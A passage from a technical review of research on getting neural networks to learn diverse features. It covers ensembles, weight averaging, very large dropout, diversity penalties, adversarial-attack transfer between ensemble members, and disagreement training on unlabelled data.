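In both directions, weight decay improved performance on the original task but harmed transfer. The harm was much larger for the network trained on CIFAR-10, perhaps because distinguishing ten classes requires fewer features than distinguishing a hundred.

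An older experiment shows the same competition between features more directly. *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) used pairs of handwritten digits in which both digits carried information about the label. When the left digit's features were easier to learn, the network learned worse features from the right digit, even though the right digit's relation to the label had not changed.

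Zhang and Bottou also looked for features that a network learns and later loses. They trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of birds with an unusually high learning rate and saved five copies during training. They then trained a new classifier to tell five unfamiliar species apart using one photograph of each. Accuracy was 65.6 per cent with the best single copy, 73.7 per cent with the five copies joined, and 76.2 per cent with five separate runs joined.

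They conclude that varied features form during training but are lost instead of accumulating. However, joining copies also averages out noise in the features they share, which could help a lot when the classifier has only one example per class. Fort and colleagues found that copies from one run mostly agree, so the high learning rate probably matters too.

### Training without labels

If labels determine which features a network drops, training without labels should preserve more features. Self-supervised methods for images typically train a network to give related activations to two altered copies of the same photograph. They must also prevent the network from giving every photograph the same activations, which pushes it to represent more of what distinguishes one photograph from another.

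Zhang and Bottou joined five ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs with SwAV, a self-supervised method. The joined network, with 118 million weights, scored 49.1 per cent on iNaturalist and 81.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. A network twice as wide as a ResNet-50, with 94 million weights, scored 47.6 and 79.5 per cent. Four joined networks trained with labels had outscored the double-width network by more, 9.2 points on iNaturalist and 5.5 on CIFAR-100. The smaller advantage with SwAV fits the idea that the training objective determines which features a single run loses.

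Results were less consistent with SimSiam, another self-supervised method. Zhang and Bottou used it to train ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested the features on CIFAR-100. Four networks trained together scored 64.4 per cent, slightly more than four trained separately (63.1) and well above a network four times as wide (59.3). Two networks did better when trained separately (59.4) than together (55.7). So separate runs aren't always necessary to get features that a wider network lacks.

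Giving the runs different objectives may add more than giving them different seeds. *Scaling of Wireless Foundation Models via Representation Diversity and Multi-Branch Architectures* (2026) combined three networks, each trained on radio signals with a different objective. The combination did better on all six tasks than each of three larger networks trained with a single objective, with the same number of output features and about a third of the weights.

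### Later comparisons

A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many weights and needs correspondingly more computation per example. The comparison on ImageNet therefore didn't give the joined networks an advantage in computation. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, argue that networks keep only the minimal features their training task requires. According to Yunis, when they matched the computation of the two approaches, the larger network still did worse out of distribution.

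Yunis repeated the ImageNet experiment with smaller networks and photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A ResNet-18 four times the usual width, with 181 million weights, scored 25.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 with a new linear classifier. Ten ordinary ResNet-18s, with 11 million weights each, scored 29.8 per cent when joined, and a penalty on similar activations raised the score further. Accuracy was far lower than in the original experiment, but the 4.7-point gap was almost the same as the 4.8-point gap between ten joined ResNet-50s and the widest network in that experiment.

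Yunis compared an ensemble of six small transformer language models with a single model that was three times as wide and took similar computation to train. All learned from short, simple stories. The ensemble had a slightly higher loss on new stories but a lower loss on Simple English Wikipedia articles. It needed no new classifier because the task was still to predict the next token.

This is weaker evidence of different features than the image results. The ensemble's loss on the articles was 7.68, so it gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,200 (geometric mean). When models predict that badly, averaging can lower the loss just by making wrong predictions less confident.

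### Keeping joined features through fine-tuning

The advantage of joined networks nearly disappears when they are all fine-tuned together. Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned four joined ResNet-50s on iNaturalist and reached 64.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.2 for one ResNet-50. When they instead fine-tuned each network separately, froze its weights, joined the four networks and trained a final classifier, accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent. A network four times as wide as one ResNet-50 reached 67.0 per cent.

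Ordinary fine-tuning uses one loss for all the parts, so it can discard features just as the original training does. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues found a related pattern in single networks in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). Partway through fine-tuning, networks pretrained on large datasets did better on out-of-distribution images than their in-distribution accuracy would predict. This advantage had vanished by the end of fine-tuning.

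Running many joined networks also takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and Bottou tried to distil their features into a single network. This student had a separate output layer for each teacher and learned to match all the teachers at once. On the bird photographs, a student distilled from five networks was as accurate as the five joined (both 76.2 per cent). But a ResNet-50 distilled from five others and then fine-tuned on iNaturalist was no better than an ordinary one.

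On tumour images from a hospital that was not in the training data, a single network averaged 66.6 per cent, twenty joined networks 76.5, and one network distilled from twenty 73.2. Joining also cut the standard deviation between repeats from 9.8 to 0.5 points, so the result depended much less on luck.

### Very large dropout

A single pretrained network may already contain many of the features that several runs would supply. Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, tried to make fine-tuning use more of them by switching off a random 90 per cent of the neurons in the last hidden layer at each step. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) had already fine-tuned a pretrained network with 50 per cent dropout in its hidden layers, which reduced its errors on handwritten digits from about 118 to 92.

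The higher dropout rate matters because a network can hold many copies of an easy feature. In Addepalli and colleagues' network, 26 of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer followed colour. If each neuron drops out half the time, all 26 disappear together about once in 67 million cases, so the final layer almost always has colour available. At a rate of 90 per cent, they all disappear in 6.5 per cent of cases, and the network can then lower its loss only by using other features.

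The network's design also helps. In a residual network such as ResNet, each block adds its output to the sum of the earlier blocks' outputs, so features from early blocks can reach the last hidden layer directly. Dropout in that layer therefore removes contributions from blocks at every depth.

Zhang and Bottou tested the method on four image datasets, each divided into four parts that have the same classes but different kinds of pictures, such as sketches and photographs. They fine-tuned on three parts, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test part. They chose the settings using only in-distribution data. The table gives mean out-of-distribution accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet.

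| Fine-tuning method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one run | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Six runs, outputs averaged | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Six runs, weights averaged | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Copies from one run, outputs averaged | 72.9 | 70.5 |
| Copies from one run, weights averaged | 72.9 | 70.6 |
| One run with 90% dropout | 74.0 | 71.4 |

Dropout at 90 per cent gave the best result on seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, but a lower rate also helped. For the ResNet-50, a rate of 50 per cent gave an average of 73.3, about two-thirds of the gain, and 95 per cent gave 73.5. Averaging the outputs of six runs that all used 90 per cent dropout raised accuracy only from 74.0 to 74.6, so dropout had already provided most of what the ensemble could add.

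The method depends on features that already exist. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on one of the datasets, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50 per cent made the results worse. They argue that fine-tuning is nearly linear, so it can change the balance of existing features but can't create new ones.

Zhang and Bottou also fine-tuned a second ResNet-50, pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs with much simpler data augmentation. Very large dropout raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 70.0 to 70.6, compared with 2.0 points for the network pretrained with CutMix and other strong augmentation. They attribute the larger gain to richer features. That would fit Oh and Yun's theory of CutMix, but Zhang and Bottou inferred the richness from the augmentation and didn't measure it separately.

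### Averaging weights

In a deep network, averaging the weights can fail even when averaging the outputs works. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, each of which passes on a weighted sum of two features. Both features and the target equal 1. In run 1, the first neuron has a weight of 1 on feature 1 and an output weight of 1, and all other weights are zero. In run 2, the second neuron has a weight of 1 on feature 2 and an output weight of 1, and all other weights are zero.

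Each run gives the right output, 1. If we average their weights, each neuron reads its feature with a weight of ½ and passes it on with a weight of ½, so it contributes ¼ and the output is ½. But if we first swap the two neurons in run 2, which doesn't change what that run computes, the averaged network reads each feature with a weight of ½ and passes on the sum with a weight of 1. Its output is 1, and it relies on both features equally.

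More generally, let w̄ be the average of the weights w₁ to w_M. For weights that are close together, the gap between the two kinds of average is about

mean of f(wᵢ) − f(w̄) ≈ ½ × mean of (wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ H (wᵢ − w̄)

where f is the network's output and H is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first-order terms cancel because the distances wᵢ − w̄ add up to zero. If the runs end twice as far apart, the gap becomes about four times as large.

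Weight averaging became popular for fine-tuned models because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues used the name "model soups" for weight averages of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different settings. The same year, Ramé and colleagues proposed "diverse weight averaging" to improve out-of-distribution accuracy. According to Zhang and Bottou, both groups observed that the averaged weights could match an ensemble of the same models, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, while needing only as much computation to run as one network.

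In Zhang and Bottou's own experiments, averaging the weights of six fine-tuning runs of the ResNet-50 gave 72.3 per cent, about the same as the 72.5 from averaging their outputs. Both gains were small, however, and the two methods do not always perform equally well. When they used very large dropout in all six runs, the averaged weights scored 52.3 per cent on one dataset of wildlife photographs, against 54.7 for the averaged outputs and 53.9 for a single run. This may be because the dropout left the runs further apart.

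### How different the averaged runs can be

Weight averaging works only if the loss stays low on the straight line between the runs' weights, at least near the middle. In the branching experiments, this happened only when the copies had shared an early part of training. Yunis found that copies from different initial runs had high loss between them even when they branched at the same point in training and then saw the data in the same order. The strongest singular vectors of their weight matrices didn't match either.

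Yunis also added random changes to the weights during training, before the strongest directions had settled. As the changes grew, the loss at points between the final networks rose, and the agreement between their strongest singular vectors disappeared at the same time. Yunis suggests that averaging keeps the parts that two networks share and shrinks the rest. The average would then lose only minor parts if the networks share their strongest ones, but would lose the parts most important to each network if they don't.

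This limits how much weight averaging can gain from different features. Lubana and colleagues argued in 2023 that two networks predict through different mechanisms when no straight line of low loss joins them. The BERT copies fit this claim, because copies with different strategies lay in separate basins. So sharing pretrained weights doesn't guarantee that averaging will work, and averaging could not combine the pairs whose strategies differed most.

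Networks joined by such a line can still use different features, as models A and B do. In deep networks, though, most differences that survive averaging arise after the runs have settled on the same strongest directions.

Reordering the neurons could in principle remove the need for a shared start, as it did in the network with two hidden neurons. Benzing and colleagues found that reordering worked for fully connected networks. Yunis cites later successes with very wide networks, but also a 2024 study in which these results did not carry over to networks of standard width. Reordering also can't match a neuron whose feature the other network never learned. For independently trained networks of ordinary size, joining the features is more reliable, though it requires running every network.

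## Training networks to differ from one another

Averaging or joining networks can't supply a feature that none of them has learned. To get networks to learn different features, researchers have added a term to the loss that penalises a network for resembling the others:

loss of network i = error on the labels + λ × similarity to the other networks

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some of these methods also need unlabelled examples from another source. Others use only the training data, and these differ mainly in where they measure similarity: in the networks' gradients, weights, activations or outputs. A network can lower any of these measures without learning a new feature, so the results depend on which way of lowering it is easiest.

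### Penalising aligned gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained a set of classifiers side by side and penalised pairs whose input gradients, the values behind a saliency map, pointed the same way. For classifiers 1 and 2 and an input x, their measure is the dot product

δ(x) = ∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x)

where g is a classifier's score for the class it ranks highest. The penalty adds up δ over all pairs of classifiers and all training examples.

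In the two-feature model, where feature 2 is always 1.1 times feature 1, the gradient is the pair of weights. Two copies of the averaged model, (0.45, 0.50), have a dot product of 0.45. Models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.91) also fit the data, and their dot product is zero. The penalty therefore favours this pair, in which each model uses a different feature.

But a dot product can also be negative. The weights (5.95, −4.50) and (−5.05, 5.50) also fit the data exactly, and their dot product is about −55. Each of these models gives the two features large weights of opposite sign and fails badly when either feature is missing. The cosine of the angle between the gradients would not reward large weights, but Teney and colleagues found that it worked no better than the dot product.

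Two classifiers can also lower the penalty by becoming very confident. A score close to 100 per cent hardly changes when the input changes slightly, so their gradients are small even if they use the same feature. This probably mattered little in practice, because the method worked equally well with the raw outputs, which don't level off.

Teney and colleagues tested the penalty on collages of four small grey pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture alone was enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still matched the label. The table gives the best network's accuracy on each test set, in per cent, so the figures in a row can come from different networks.

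| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, different seeds only | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 32 networks with dropout | 98.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| 8 networks with the gradient penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
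| One network, only that picture informative in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

When the 32 networks differed only in their seeds, all of them used the digit. After the penalty was added, each of the other pictures was learned by some of the networks, though not quite as well as by a network that had no easier picture to use. Choosing the best of 32 networks on the test images inflates the figures only slightly, because each test set had 10,240 collages and the best of 32 networks that guessed would score about 51 per cent. Most networks specialised in a single picture. In one breakdown, the network that did best on house numbers scored 79.3 per cent on them and 51.0 per cent on digits.

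The networks had to be trained together for this to work. When Teney and colleagues trained them one after another, each new network used a different pixel of the same digit, and none used another picture, even after a very large number of networks. Using different pixels is enough to make two networks' gradients perpendicular, even though a different pixel is hardly a new feature.

The collages also suit the method because their four pictures occupy separate pixels, so a network that uses the digit and one that uses the vehicle have perpendicular gradients. Networks that used different features of the same pixels, such as colour and texture, could have overlapping gradients.

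### Choosing one network from the set

All the networks in such a set fit the training data, so that data can't show which one relies on the right feature. Teney and colleagues leave the choice of network to a separate step that needs outside information, such as a small labelled set from another source, or an expert's judgment, based on the gradients, of which networks respond to the background and should be rejected. Their results mostly show what a perfect choice would achieve, because they report the network that scored best on the test data.

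They also trained small classifiers on the frozen features of a pretrained ResNet-50 to recognise six activities in photographs. The settings differed between training and test. For example, the training photographs might show people climbing rock and the test photographs people climbing ice. The best of 64 classifiers scored 64.9 per cent without the penalty and 67.1 per cent with it. Averaging all 64 gave 63.1 per cent without the penalty and 66.1 per cent with it, so the gain didn't depend entirely on picking the best classifier.

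The size of that gain is uncertain because the researchers also used the test photographs to set the strength of the penalty. They tuned the competing methods the same way, and the best classifier trained with spectral decoupling, the penalty on raw outputs proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, scored 67.0 per cent. Spectral decoupling made no difference on the collages, where every picture perfectly predicted the label and the networks used only the digit.

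On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The best network averaged 84.2 per cent with the penalty and 82.9 without it. To check that the best network hadn't just been lucky on the test images, they took the networks that scored best on paintings and used them to detect horses and people in a different collection. The probability that these networks ranked an image with the object above one without it was 79.7 per cent with the penalty and 74.6 without, so the penalty also helped on new data.

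### Blocking the directions of earlier networks

Yunis trained networks one after another and prevented each from using the main weight directions of those before it. Yunis treats the strongest parts of each weight matrix, those with the largest singular values, as the network's most important features. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way until it fits the training data.
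2. For each weight matrix, store the input directions of the three strongest parts.
3. Reset the weights and train again, but remove from every update whatever lies along a stored direction.
4. Add the new network's three strongest directions to the store, and repeat from step 3.

If the columns of V are the stored directions, step 3 replaces each gradient ∇W with

∇W (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if the only stored direction is (0, 1), the gradient (0.3, 0.5) becomes (0.3, 0). The method treats the weights themselves in the same way.

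Whether this produces a new feature depends on how the first network stored the old one. Suppose the first round in the two-feature model ends at (0, 0.91). The second round can then use only feature 1 and ends at (1, 0). But if the first round starts at (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (0.45, 0.50), which lies along (1, 1.1). Removing that direction leaves only (1.1, −1), along which the output is zero for every training example. The second network then can't fit the data at all, although either feature alone would have been enough.

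The joined images of digits and photographs avoid this problem because the two halves occupy separate pixels. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on these images for up to 50 rounds. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer detected digits and put little weight on the photograph.

In the early rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class produced almost 100 per cent error, while swapping the photograph had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the digit barely raised the error above its ordinary rate, while swapping the photograph produced more than 70 per cent error. These later networks therefore relied mainly on the photograph, since a network that used only the photograph and was normally right 70 per cent of the time would be wrong 70 per cent of the time after the swap. They were also less accurate on new images, as we would expect,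 because telling a car from a truck is harder than telling a zero from a one.

The networks shifted gradually from the digits to the photographs. In the middle rounds, they used finer and finer details of the digits, much as Teney and colleagues' networks kept finding another pixel. They used the photographs only after the stored directions had removed most of the useful information about the digits.

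Yunis also tried two alternatives, but the networks didn't learn the photographs with either. The first flattened each weight matrix into one long list of numbers before removing the earlier directions. Two lists of thousands of numbers can be perpendicular even when their networks do almost the same thing. The second used the optimiser Muon, which makes more even updates, but these didn't overcome the networks' tendency to learn the easy feature in this extreme case.

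The method was much less useful for larger networks. In Yunis's ImageNet experiment, ten joined ResNet-18s scored 30.4 per cent on CIFAR-100 with the blocked directions and 29.8 per cent with ordinary random starts. This 0.6-point difference was not much larger than the variation between repeats. CKA, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, was also about the same for the two groups.

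Yunis suspects that the features are reordered copies of the earlier ones. Another explanation may be that two perpendicular directions can respond to almost the same thing. Suppose one direction has a weight of 1 on its first input and 0.1 on each of 100 others, and the second has 1 on the first and −0.1 on the others. Their dot product is 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0, so they are perpendicular. But if only the first input carries a useful signal, both directions detect the same feature.

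### Penalising similar activations

Since reordering neurons doesn't change CKA, Yunis next used CKA itself as the penalty. The first network trains normally. For each batch of examples, every later network i is compared with a randomly chosen earlier network j, and its loss is

cross-entropy + γ × average CKA(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two networks' activations at the same layer, and the average is over several layers. Drawing one earlier network at a time saves memory. The best value of γ for images was 10, which is a strong penalty: CKA can be as high as 1, adding 10 to the loss, while guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

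Irrelevant activity could also satisfy this penalty. Suppose two networks each represent one feature, and the second adds an unrelated signal three times as large. The signal's variance is nine times that of the feature, and CKA falls from 1 to

1 / √(1 + 9²) ≈ 0.11

The second network's last layer can give the added signal zero weight, leaving its predictions exactly as they were.

On images, ten joined networks trained with the penalty scored 35.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 29.8 per cent for ten networks with different seeds. The networks therefore added useful signals and not only noise, because noise would not help a new classifier tell a hundred unfamiliar classes apart. The 35.7 per cent is the best result from a search over layers and values of γ, but the gap is more than ten times the variation between repeats, so the search is unlikely to explain all of it.

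A more important limit is that Yunis trained these networks on only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to save time. Zhang and Bottou's CIFAR-10 results suggested that a network needs few features to tell so few classes apart, which leaves many others for a penalty to add. The gain could be smaller with all 1,000 classes, where each network already has to learn more.

The CKA penalty didn't help Yunis's six small language models. Their loss on the Simple English Wikipedia articles was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 with different seeds alone. Yunis also tried versions of the penalty that compared the average activations for each text, individual tokens, or random projections of the activations onto fewer dimensions. None did better, with losses from 7.69 to 7.72.

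To find out why, Yunis compared the networks' gradients as well as their activations. The gradient of the loss at a layer shows how that layer's activations would have to change to improve the prediction. If two networks' gradients arrange the examples the same way, the networks probably have similar errors left to correct. In the image networks, the penalty lowered the CKA of both the activations and the gradients. In the language models, it lowered the CKA of the activations, but the CKA of the gradients stayed as high as with different seeds.

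Yunis concludes that the language models had rearranged their activations without changing their predictions. The proposed explanation is that an image network can classify its training images perfectly and still have capacity left to represent them differently, while a language model never reaches zero error and needs most of its capacity for the task.

However, the gradient test would find some similarity even between networks that used quite different features, because all the networks train on the same right answers. The gradient at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the right answer (1 for the right token and 0 for every other), so the shared answers add to the similarity, especially where the networks' predictions are poor. A swap test on known features of the text would be more direct evidence.

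### Rewarding different outputs

After these results, Yunis turned to the outputs, since two networks that make different predictions must be computing different functions. The classic method is negative correlation learning, which researchers first developed for regression. In the general form that Yunis gives, the loss is

error of the averaged output − γ × average difference between each member's output and the average

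When the loss rewards disagreement, networks trained with squared error can lower it without learning anything. If two networks output 1 + d and 1 − d for a target of 1, their average is exactly right and their spread is d². With a weight of γ on the spread, the loss is −γd², which falls without limit as d grows, and each network only has to add a constant to its output. Probabilities are bounded, but a classifier can still differ from the others by becoming less certain, which is how forced disagreement harmed Abe and colleagues' large image networks.

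The reward also does not increase when networks use different features that always occur together, as in the joined images, because the networks still produce the same outputs.

Yunis trained the language models one after another because earlier work had found that training them jointly can lead to poor solutions. Each new model was rewarded for moving its output away from the average of that output and the output of a randomly chosen earlier model. In one version, the reward depended only on the probabilities given to the correct token.

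Another approach gives more weight to what earlier models got wrong. If an earlier model gave the right token a probability p, the next model's loss on that token has the weight

1 + γ(1 − p)

which Yunis then rescales so that the weights in each sequence add up to 1. With γ = 1, a token with p = 0.1 counts about 1.7 times as much as one with p = 0.9. A variant gives extra weight to tokens on which the earlier model was uncertain, whether or not it was right.

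| Method, six language models | Loss on Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 7.68 |
| CKA penalty | 7.69 |
| Negative correlation, all tokens | 7.69 |
| Negative correlation, right token only | 7.66 |
| More weight on earlier errors | 7.66 |
| More weight on the largest earlier errors only | 7.65 |
| More weight on uncertain predictions | 7.65 |

With the largest improvement, 0.03, the models gave the right token about 3 per cent more probability (as a geometric mean). Each figure is the best of several settings and varies by 0.01 to 0.03 between repeats, and Yunis counts none of these differences as a real improvement. The thesis also gives both 7.65 and 7.68 for what appear to be the same models, averaged equally, so differences of this size may well be noise. Giving more influence to the more confident models didn't help either.

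Reweighting errors works only if the earlier network makes some. On the joined images, the first network fits every training example by using the digit, so the weights are all nearly equal and don't push the next network toward using the photograph. Language models make plenty of errors, but many are on tokens that no model could predict. Yunis suggests that the method doesn't separate different predictions that are right from those that are wrong.

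The language models may have learned new features despite these null results. They predicted the articles so badly that a useful new feature might not have shown up in the results.

The experiments on weight directions, CKA and language models all come from one doctoral thesis, which used small networks and repeated each experiment five times. Of these results, the gain from the CKA penalty on images most needs an independent test, ideally with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a fixed rule for choosing γ.

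### Why attacks on one network work on another

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. Usually the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the pixel values in the direction that raises the network's loss and reduces any change larger than ε to ε.

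Tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large effect because an image has so many of them. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every colour value by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the harmful direction moves the output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92.

On a second classifier with weights of the same size but unrelated signs, most of these changes would cancel out, leaving a typical effect of only 0.017. Yet an attack on one network often fools another that was trained separately, which researchers call transfer. If the networks had nothing in common, this cancellation would make transfer rare.

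*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) relies on an explanation that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. Image collections contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can erase or reverse. People don't see these "non-robust" features, but networks use them, and networks with different seeds tend to learn similar ones. An attack that alters such a pattern fools every network that relies on it. Testing whether attacks transfer between networks is therefore also a way to test for shared features. Unlike a swap test, it doesn't require anyone to name the feature in advance.

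Training networks to have different weaknesses could stop attacks from transferring between them, but it wouldn't protect the ensemble from an attacker with access to all its members. That attacker can compute the input change that most harms the averaged output. With two unrelated linear classifiers like those in the example, this change moves the average by 0.46, half as much as an attack on a single classifier. With eight, the average still moves by about 0.25.

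### Ensembles trained to resist attacks

An early method of this kind, from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, makes the networks differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. This leaves each network free to favour the right class. They call the method adaptive diversity promotion. For K networks, the loss is

Σ cross-entropy of each network − α × H − β × log D

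Here H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. Each network's probabilities for the wrong classes form a vector, which is scaled to length 1, and D is the squared volume that these vectors span. D is 1 when the vectors are all perpendicular, meaning that no two networks give probability to the same wrong class, and 0 when two vectors are identical.

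Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, D has no effect on the best solution. Each network gives the right class a probability of 1, as it would with ordinary training. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes so that D can influence how the networks divide it.

With three networks, ten classes and the paper's setting of α = 2, the best solution under the formula has each network give the right class a probability of only about 59 per cent. Each network divides the rest equally among three wrong classes that no other network uses, at about 14 per cent each. For a photograph of a dog, one network might assign these probabilities to car, frog and ship, and another to plane, truck and cat.

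The proof holds for any division of the wrong classes. A network could therefore recognise a dog from the same evidence as the others and give the leftover probability to its own fixed list of classes. It would then satisfy the diversity term completely without learning any new feature of the image.

In the original tests, which attacked three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of projected gradient descent, the full method raised accuracy under attack from 23.4 to 48.4 per cent at ε = 0.01, and from 6.6 to 30.4 per cent at ε = 0.02. The entropy term alone raised it to 43.2 and 26.8 per cent, which is about four-fifths of the gain. Pang and colleagues note that this term alone also made the networks' wrong-class probabilities more varied.

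A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined a series of defences, including this one, with attacks adapted to each. Yang and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the ensembles were still highly vulnerable.

Attack transfer is a more direct test of whether the networks had become different. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that if the method prevents transfer, attacks computed on a substitute network should fail. Yang and colleagues found that 60 to 70 per cent of successful attacks on one member of an ensemble also fooled another member of the same ensemble.

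They ran the same test on a method that penalises the cosine between the networks' input gradients, much like the penalty on the collages. More than 80 per cent of attacks still transferred between two of the three networks. A gradient describes only how a network responds to very small changes to one input, so two networks can have different gradients there and still fail in the same way when the changes are slightly larger.

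DVERGE, Yang and colleagues' own method, trains each network on the weaknesses of the others. It takes a photograph of, say, a car and changes it slightly until the activations of network j resemble those for a dog. The photograph still looks like a car, but network j responds to it as a dog. Network i then learns to label it "car". If x′ⱼ is the altered photograph and y its true label, network i minimises

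Σ over j ≠ i of the cross-entropy of network i on (x′ⱼ, y)

The networks take turns training, so each keeps adapting to the others' current weaknesses. To lower this loss, network i has to stop relying on the pattern that misled network j and use either a different faint pattern or something more robust, such as the car's shape.

With three networks, only 3 to 6 per cent of successful attacks on one network also worked on another. The ensemble kept about the same accuracy on unaltered photographs, and larger ensembles resisted transferred attacks better. This is strong evidence that training can give networks different weaknesses, though it doesn't show that they had learned features a person would recognise.

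Yang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy stays quite low when the attacker has full access to the ensemble, as the linear example would suggest. Adding adversarial training, in which each network also learns from attacks on itself, improved accuracy. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination resisted transferred attacks better but strong attacks with full access worse. They attribute the weaker resistance to limited capacity, since a network that learns varied faint patterns has less capacity left for robust features.

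A later method, *TRS* (2021), combines different gradients with smoothness, meaning that each network's gradient changes only slowly from one input to the next. For a small change d to the input, the output changes by about

g · d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. A penalty on gradients affects only the first term. Smoothness keeps the second term small, so that gradients that differ at a training image still describe how the networks behave nearby.

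*TRS* reports that DVERGE did better against weak attacks that follow a single gradient, while TRS did better against stronger attacks with many steps. The suggested reason is that DVERGE mainly protects the directions that attacks on the other members use, while TRS makes the networks' predictions more consistent in all directions.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested all three methods, again with three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, but in ensembles that pick one member at random for each input instead of averaging. Attacks on one member mostly failed on the others, as the methods were designed to ensure. But a stronger attack called ARC lowered the accuracy of all three ensembles more than the standard attack did, and by a large margin for DVERGE and TRS. Although the networks had different weaknesses, an attacker could still find changes to the image that exploited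 several weaknesses at once.

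## Using unlabelled data to find and choose between explanations

Penalties that use only the training data are limited because, when two features agree on every training example, only inputs on which they conflict can show which one a network uses. Such inputs are often easy to collect without labels. For example, many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network can learn to detect the drain. X-rays taken before treatment would distinguish a network that detects drains from one that detects collapsed lungs, even without labels.

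*Different way classifiers can be diverse*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, suggests using a varied set of unlabelled images to judge whether two classifiers are independent. They would count as independent if they gave similar answers on the training photographs, but knowing the first one's answers on the unlabelled images didn't help predict the second one's. Armstrong expected networks that differ only in their random seeds to converge on an easy feature such as colour. In 2022, two research groups published training methods that use unlabelled data to prevent this.

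### Training a second network to disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree: Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability*, call their method D-BAT, for "diversity-by-disagreement training". (The X-ray study by Watson and colleagues has the same main title.) They train network 1 in the ordinary way, then train network 2 with the loss

error on the labelled data + α × agreement with network 1 on the unlabelled data

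With two classes, 0 and 1, the agreement on one input is

−log(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0))

where p₁(0) is the probability that network 1 gives to class 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the chance that two answers would differ if we drew one at random from each network's probabilities.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example in which the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. Network 1 has learned to classify by the background, so it gives "camel" a probability of 90 per cent for an unlabelled photograph of a cow on sand. If network 2 also uses the background and gives the same probability, the agreement loss is −log(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = −log 0.18, or 1.71. If network 2 uses the animal and gives "cow" 90 per cent, the loss is −log(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = −log 0.82, or 0.20.

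Both versions of network 2 fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the agreement term favours the one that uses the animal. A network that assigned each answer a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, so becoming uncertain helps less than switching features does.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove a simple case of this, in which two features always match the label in the training data but conflict on every unlabelled input. If network 1 uses only the first feature, the best network 2 uses only the second.

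The best value of α ranged from 1 down to 0.000001. The researchers say large networks needed small values because they can find ways to disagree without learning a new feature. If the unlabelled photographs look different from the labelled ones, for example because they come from another camera, network 2 can learn to tell the two sets apart. It can then satisfy both parts of the loss by using the background in both sets but reversing its answers on the unlabelled one.

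### Training classifiers to be independent

Lee and colleagues wanted to rule out such reversed copies, because a classifier and its exact opposite use the same feature. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several final layers, called heads, all at the same time. For each pair of heads, it penalises the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled data:

I = Σ p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

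Here p(a, b) is how often the first head predicts a while the second predicts b, and the sum covers every combination of predictions. The result is zero when one head's predictions don't help to predict the other's, which is close to Armstrong's definition of independence. It would also be zero if one head gave every unlabelled image the same label, so an optional term keeps the proportion of each class in a head's predictions near an expected value.

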